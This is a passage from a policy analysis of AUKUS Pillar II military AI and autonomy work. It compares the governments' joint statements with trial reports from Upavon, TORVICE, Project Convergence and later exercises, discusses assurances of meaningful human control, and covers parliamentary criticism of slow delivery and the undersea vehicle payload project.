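The missing name is the weakest piece of evidence, because the project went on. In June 2026 the British government told Parliament that its AUKUS work on AI rested on a RAAIT "Project Arrangement" signed in 2024, as UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) records. According to an answer on Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), the agreement is meant to speed up "joint development and integration" and to test how dependable the systems are. So in the year when they had hoped to bring RAAIT into national programmes, the three governments were still signing the agreement for developing it together. (The second answer calls the project "Resilient Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Technologies", so it is safer to search for the abbreviation.)

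The 2024 aim for the targeting tools was probably not met on time. The ministers announced the sonobuoy deployment when only some of the aircraft had the software, and they would have had good reason to announce a similar success with RAAIT.

### What the ministers said about secrecy

The ministers mentioned classified work in both detailed and vague statements. They did so in December 2023, when they described seven technology projects, and in April 2024, when they included only one sentence about the technology. The December 2022 statement also has very little detail, but it doesn't mention classified work.

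The written statement of September 2024 describes the sonobuoy software without calling it classified. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defence Ministers* (2024) records that Marles called it "classified advanced algorithms" at the press conference that day, so the omission does not show that the partners had lifted the secrecy. The ministers made public that the algorithms existed, which aircraft carried them and what they were for.

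## How the statements compare with trial reports and later results

### What the forces tested

The demonstration that the leaders praised in September 2023 had taken place on 28 April at Upavon in Wiltshire, England. The US Department of Defense reported that Australian, British and American equipment worked as a swarm, a group of machines sharing one task, to detect and track military targets in real time. The teams retrained their AI models (the programs that recognise targets) in flight and passed models from one country to another. Retraining helps because a model that recognises a tank in open country may miss the same tank under trees. Exchanging models helps because an ally may already have one that recognises the target.

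The next trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), tested the "resilient" part of RAAIT more directly than any other trial. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Savage (2024), writing for Janes, reported that Britain sent two Viking ground vehicles and the United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors fitted with a US Army autonomy system. Australia attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and disruption of navigation signals such as GPS. According to the UK Government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions", such as scouting a route, under these attacks so that engineers could find and fix weaknesses.

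In early 2024 the partners took RAAIT to Project Convergence, an American-led experiment. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint team on the ground retrained AI models and loaded them onto the aircraft. The UK Government wrote that the drones let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground", but the Australian Department of Defence (2024) described only simulated strikes. In the Australian account, Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon said one practical benefit was that the partners no longer trained their systems only on American operational data.

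The fourth public result was that American patrol aircraft used British sonobuoy algorithms in late 2023. The UK Government called this a "significant milestone", but running the algorithms on another country's aircraft does not show that they help find submarines more reliably.

None of the governments' accounts of this work gives a performance figure. To judge the swarms, a reader would need to know what share of the targets the drones found, how many false alarms they raised, and how much the retraining helped. Judging TORVICE would require comparing how many missions succeeded under attack with how many succeeded undisturbed. For the sonobuoy software, a reader would need to know how much time operators saved or how many more contacts they identified. British officials wrote that Project Convergence showed "significant improvements" since Upavon but did not quantify them.

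Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the partners published how much jamming a vehicle can withstand, an opponent would know how much to use. The reason for withholding how long it takes to retrain a model, or how many missions the vehicles at Cultana attempted, is less clear.

Officials tended to describe progress without figures, as a series of overlapping firsts. They called Upavon the "first" AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy. According to the British account of Project Convergence, the three nations had trialled an integration of autonomy and AI "for the first time". In June 2026 a British minister told the UK Parliament that the partners had tested the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems" at Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025. Each claim may be true of a particular combination of equipment, but together they give little indication of how far the technology has advanced.

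The 2026 Army Warfighting Experiment in England gives a better idea of what the software did, because a soldier who took part described it. ADS's *Drone swarms central to AWE26* (2026) reported on the event by April, and the Australian Department of Defence (2026) published a fuller account in June. Soldiers from the three armies spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain, in almost constant rain, using drones to look for targets in woodland. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, called the system "pretty simple AI software". The drones flew to an area, divided it among themselves, scanned it and sent back images. The models got better at spotting targets through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation.

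Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two at earlier exercises. That is progress, but modest for work that began three years earlier with a swarm at Upavon. The account again gives no accuracy figures, although the experiment ended with assessed missions. An Australian colonel at the experiment said that autonomous systems "are no longer experimental".

### Assurances about safety, law and human control

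The trial releases contain something that the joint statements lack, which is a promise about how the partners will use AI.

| Text | Assurance about AI |
|---|---|
| US release on Upavon | "shared values of safe and responsible AI" |
| UK release on TORVICE, February 2024 | International law and "safe and responsible use of AI" |
| UK release on Project Convergence, August 2024 | Safe and responsible use, with "context-appropriate meaningful human control" |
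| Australian release on Project Convergence, same day | "safe and responsible use of AI" |
| Five main joint statements, 2021 to 2024 | None |

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real influence over what an AI-enabled weapon or system does. It is the strongest of these assurances, and only the British release of the two published on 9 August 2024 contains it. The term "context-appropriate" does not specify how much a person must do. A person might have to approve every strike in one situation and only supervise the system in another, and British officials did not say which situations would require approval.

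The lack of an assurance about human control of AI means little in four of the five joint statements, because the leaders and ministers mentioned AI only in a list or not at all. It matters more in the December 2023 statement, where the defence ministers announced AI for precision targeting. They affirmed their international legal obligations but made no specific promise about human control of the AI.

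The AUKUS partners were far more careful about nuclear material than about military AI. In the 2021 launch statement, Australia committed to the highest standards of safeguards, verification and accounting, and to fulfilling its obligations with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. This must be partly because nuclear material is covered by a treaty and an inspectorate, while military AI has neither. Still, the partners could write detailed assurances into a joint statement when they expected other countries to worry.

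Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum thinks the partners need more than general promises. In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he warns that an autonomous vehicle that misreads a signal in disputed waters could escalate a confrontation before any human can react. Afterwards, it might be hard to tell whether the act was deliberate or a fault. He wants Australia to write a doctrine on meaningful human control that identifies when a person must intervene, and he wants the three countries to agree when undersea systems may operate without direct oversight.

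The Australian Parliament's *Chapter 5*, from an inquiry that covered AI and autonomous weapons, records the Department of Defence's position that existing international law applies to new weapons as it does to old ones. Australia reviews the legality of each new or materially modified weapon before buying or using it, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The department said it would not deploy a weapon that failed this review. The parliamentary subcommittee found this persuasive.

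All three AUKUS countries had also endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI by November 2023, a month before the ministers announced RAAIT. InnovationAus' *Australia joins US-led push for military AI norms* reports that it contains ten principles. The principles include having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, testing systems rigorously before deploying them, and operating AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

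The Australian Human Rights Commission objected that Article 36 reviews depend on good faith. Governments do not have to publish the results, and no mechanism forces a country to carry out a review. The United States has not ratified the protocol that contains Article 36, though it reviews weapons under its own policy.

The reply is right that the missing sentence leaves no legal vacuum, since an Australian commander is bound by the same law whether or not AUKUS ministers mention it. It is less convincing about what is new in AUKUS. The partners have shown that they can retrain a model during a flight and transfer it to another country's drone. The reply leaves open whether that counts as a material modification and, if so, who reviews it and when. The research organisation RAND told the Australian inquiry that countries including Britain and the United States define levels of autonomy in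 ways that differ "to some legally significant degree". The three partners could therefore each have a sound national policy and still reach different answers about the same shared system. A joint statement would be a natural place to settle the matter.

British MPs have not pressed the point much. The Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) left out weapons ethics because a House of Lords committee had covered the subject in 2023. It treated Pillar II mainly as a "generational opportunity" for British industry.

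### The argument over delivery

The same committee was much less hopeful fifteen months later. In its report of 28 April 2026, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), it found that progress on advanced technology across the three countries "has been inadequate" and that Pillar II "is rapidly losing credibility". The MPs wanted the governments to agree on priority programmes and deliver them quickly. They said plans to bring in more countries should wait until there was tangible progress.

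Much of the evidence came from a hearing on 2 December 2025, which the UK Defence Journal reported. Ian Roome, an MP, said companies were "spending money on assumptions" because nobody had told them what AUKUS wanted. Fred Thomas, another MP, questioned whether the exercises counted as Pillar II achievements, since they used equipment that the countries had developed separately. Air Marshal Tim Jones, giving evidence for the Ministry of Defence, accepted that the trials had not yet led to equipment in large numbers: "We are not scaling these things yet."

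Matthew Evans of the trade association techUK was also critical. In another session reported by the UK Defence Journal, he told the committee, "We have not fulfilled the ambition of Pillar 2 yet".

Government witnesses defended Pillar II as long-term work on emerging technologies. Luke Pollard, the defence minister, said that it lacked the clarity of the submarine programme because the technology was complex, not because anyone had managed it badly. This defence is fair for quantum research, where nobody can say when a useful device will arrive, but weaker for AI, where critics can point to the governments' own statements. The ministers themselves chose 2024 as the year for bringing RAAIT into national programmes, and they said they had already demonstrated the sonobuoy software.

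On 8 June 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told the UK Parliament that Britain remained committed to "full steam ahead" on AUKUS, with "pace, focus and significant investment", and that a full response to the committee would follow. The response appeared on 9 July as the Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026). By then the governments had at least partly met one of the committee's demands by choosing a priority project.

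### The statements of December 2025 and May 2026

The defence ministers met at the Pentagon on 10 December 2025, eight days after Pollard and Jones had appeared before the MPs. Their slogan was "Full steam ahead". Pete Hegseth had by then replaced Austin as the American representative. The UK Government's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting Trilateral Joint Statement* (2025) opens with infrastructure and workers for the submarine industry, and names no Pillar II technology in that opening.

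The ministers launched the signature project on payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs) in their next statement, on 30 May 2026. The statement's paragraph on Pillar II, in the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore*, lists tasks from protecting seabed infrastructure to hunting mines but does not mention AI or autonomy.

Mako calls these payloads "AI-enabled", which goes further than the ministers did. He may well be right about some of them, because a vehicle out of radio contact needs software to interpret its sensor data. But the ministers committed only to payloads, and the governments could deliver all of them without showing any progress on AI.

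### RAAIT and the P-8A since mid-2026

RAAIT continues, mostly as research. The British government said in June 2026 that the partners had developed early versions of an "AI Toolbox", meant to let them train, retrain and share models quickly, and had tested it at the Army Warfighting Experiment. Hing-Wah Kwok of Australia's defence science agency said common standards let the partners exchange retrained models rapidly in the field. This work builds directly on what the teams first did at Upavon. There appears to be no public example of an ordinary unit using a RAAIT system outside trials and exercises.

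The sonobuoy software has progressed further. Pollard told MPs in June that Britain was benefiting from data and lessons from its partners' use of the algorithms even before flying the software itself, according to Parallel Parliament. There seems to have been no news of a first British flight since.

In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief from the Australian think tank ASPI, Bryce Barros argues that the partners should judge such projects by how long it takes to get from an agreed military need to the first equipment in users' hands, and by whether the equipment performs as required. He says counting demonstrations is not enough because a successful experiment does not by itself put anything into service.

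The governments have not published when they agreed that the sonobuoy software was needed, so only part of Barros's measure can be applied. The algorithms took about 19 months to reach an Australian P-8 after the demonstration that ministers reported in December 2023, and Britain was still waiting for them after 30 months. This is slow for software that all three countries can install on the same type of aircraft, and it is the best public result AUKUS has for AI.

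### Undersea vehicles and the 2027 date

There is much more news about undersea vehicles. On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) described the launch as historic. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, adds that the torpedo was inert and that the two navies called the test a "proof of concept launch". The navies mainly wanted to show that the weapon and the vehicle could work together.

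In October the partners took crewed and uncrewed vessels to San Diego for Maritime Big Play Pacific. Britain led the submarine-hunting part and brought 13 uncrewed surface vehicles and four underwater gliders. After the exercise, Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) reported that Britain would lead work on three payloads for the UUVs of all three countries:

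- a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many points along the vehicle's path into one sharp image
- a sensor for detecting submarines, which the vehicle can deploy
- a "non-kinetic effector", a device that acts on a target without striking it.

The payloads are meant to detect and classify threats, among other things. The partners already use AI for this kind of classification work in the sonobuoy project, but the report does not mention AI. Shephard's *Five years on* names shared payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare as likely priorities for Pillar II, so AI may continue to appear mainly as a component of other equipment.

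Australia has gone furthest in delivering uncrewed vehicles to its navy. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, said in the Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), published on 19 October, that Ghost Shark UUVs were leaving the factory "at an increasing rate" for the Royal Australian Navy. The government also revealed payloads for three types of uncrewed vessel, including sea mines, supply caches and aerial drones.

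Ghost Shark is an Australian programme with its own A$1.7 billion budget, and the ministers wrote only that the new payloads complement the AUKUS project. By contrast, the Australian Parliament's *Chapter 4* notes that Australia's investment programme for 2024–25 to 2033–34 does not specify how much will go to Pillar II. The most solid results in this field have come from a national programme with a budget, which supports Thomas's complaint about what counts as an AUKUS achievement.

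The 2027 target for the AUKUS payloads can be checked soon, but officials have worded it differently. In May the ministers promised that delivery would start in 2027. In June Pollard told the UK Parliament that the first capabilities were "expected to be in service by 2027", and the November report says the three payloads will be available to the fleets "from 2027". Pollard's version is the hardest to meet, because a navy can take delivery of a sonar long before its crews are ready to use it.
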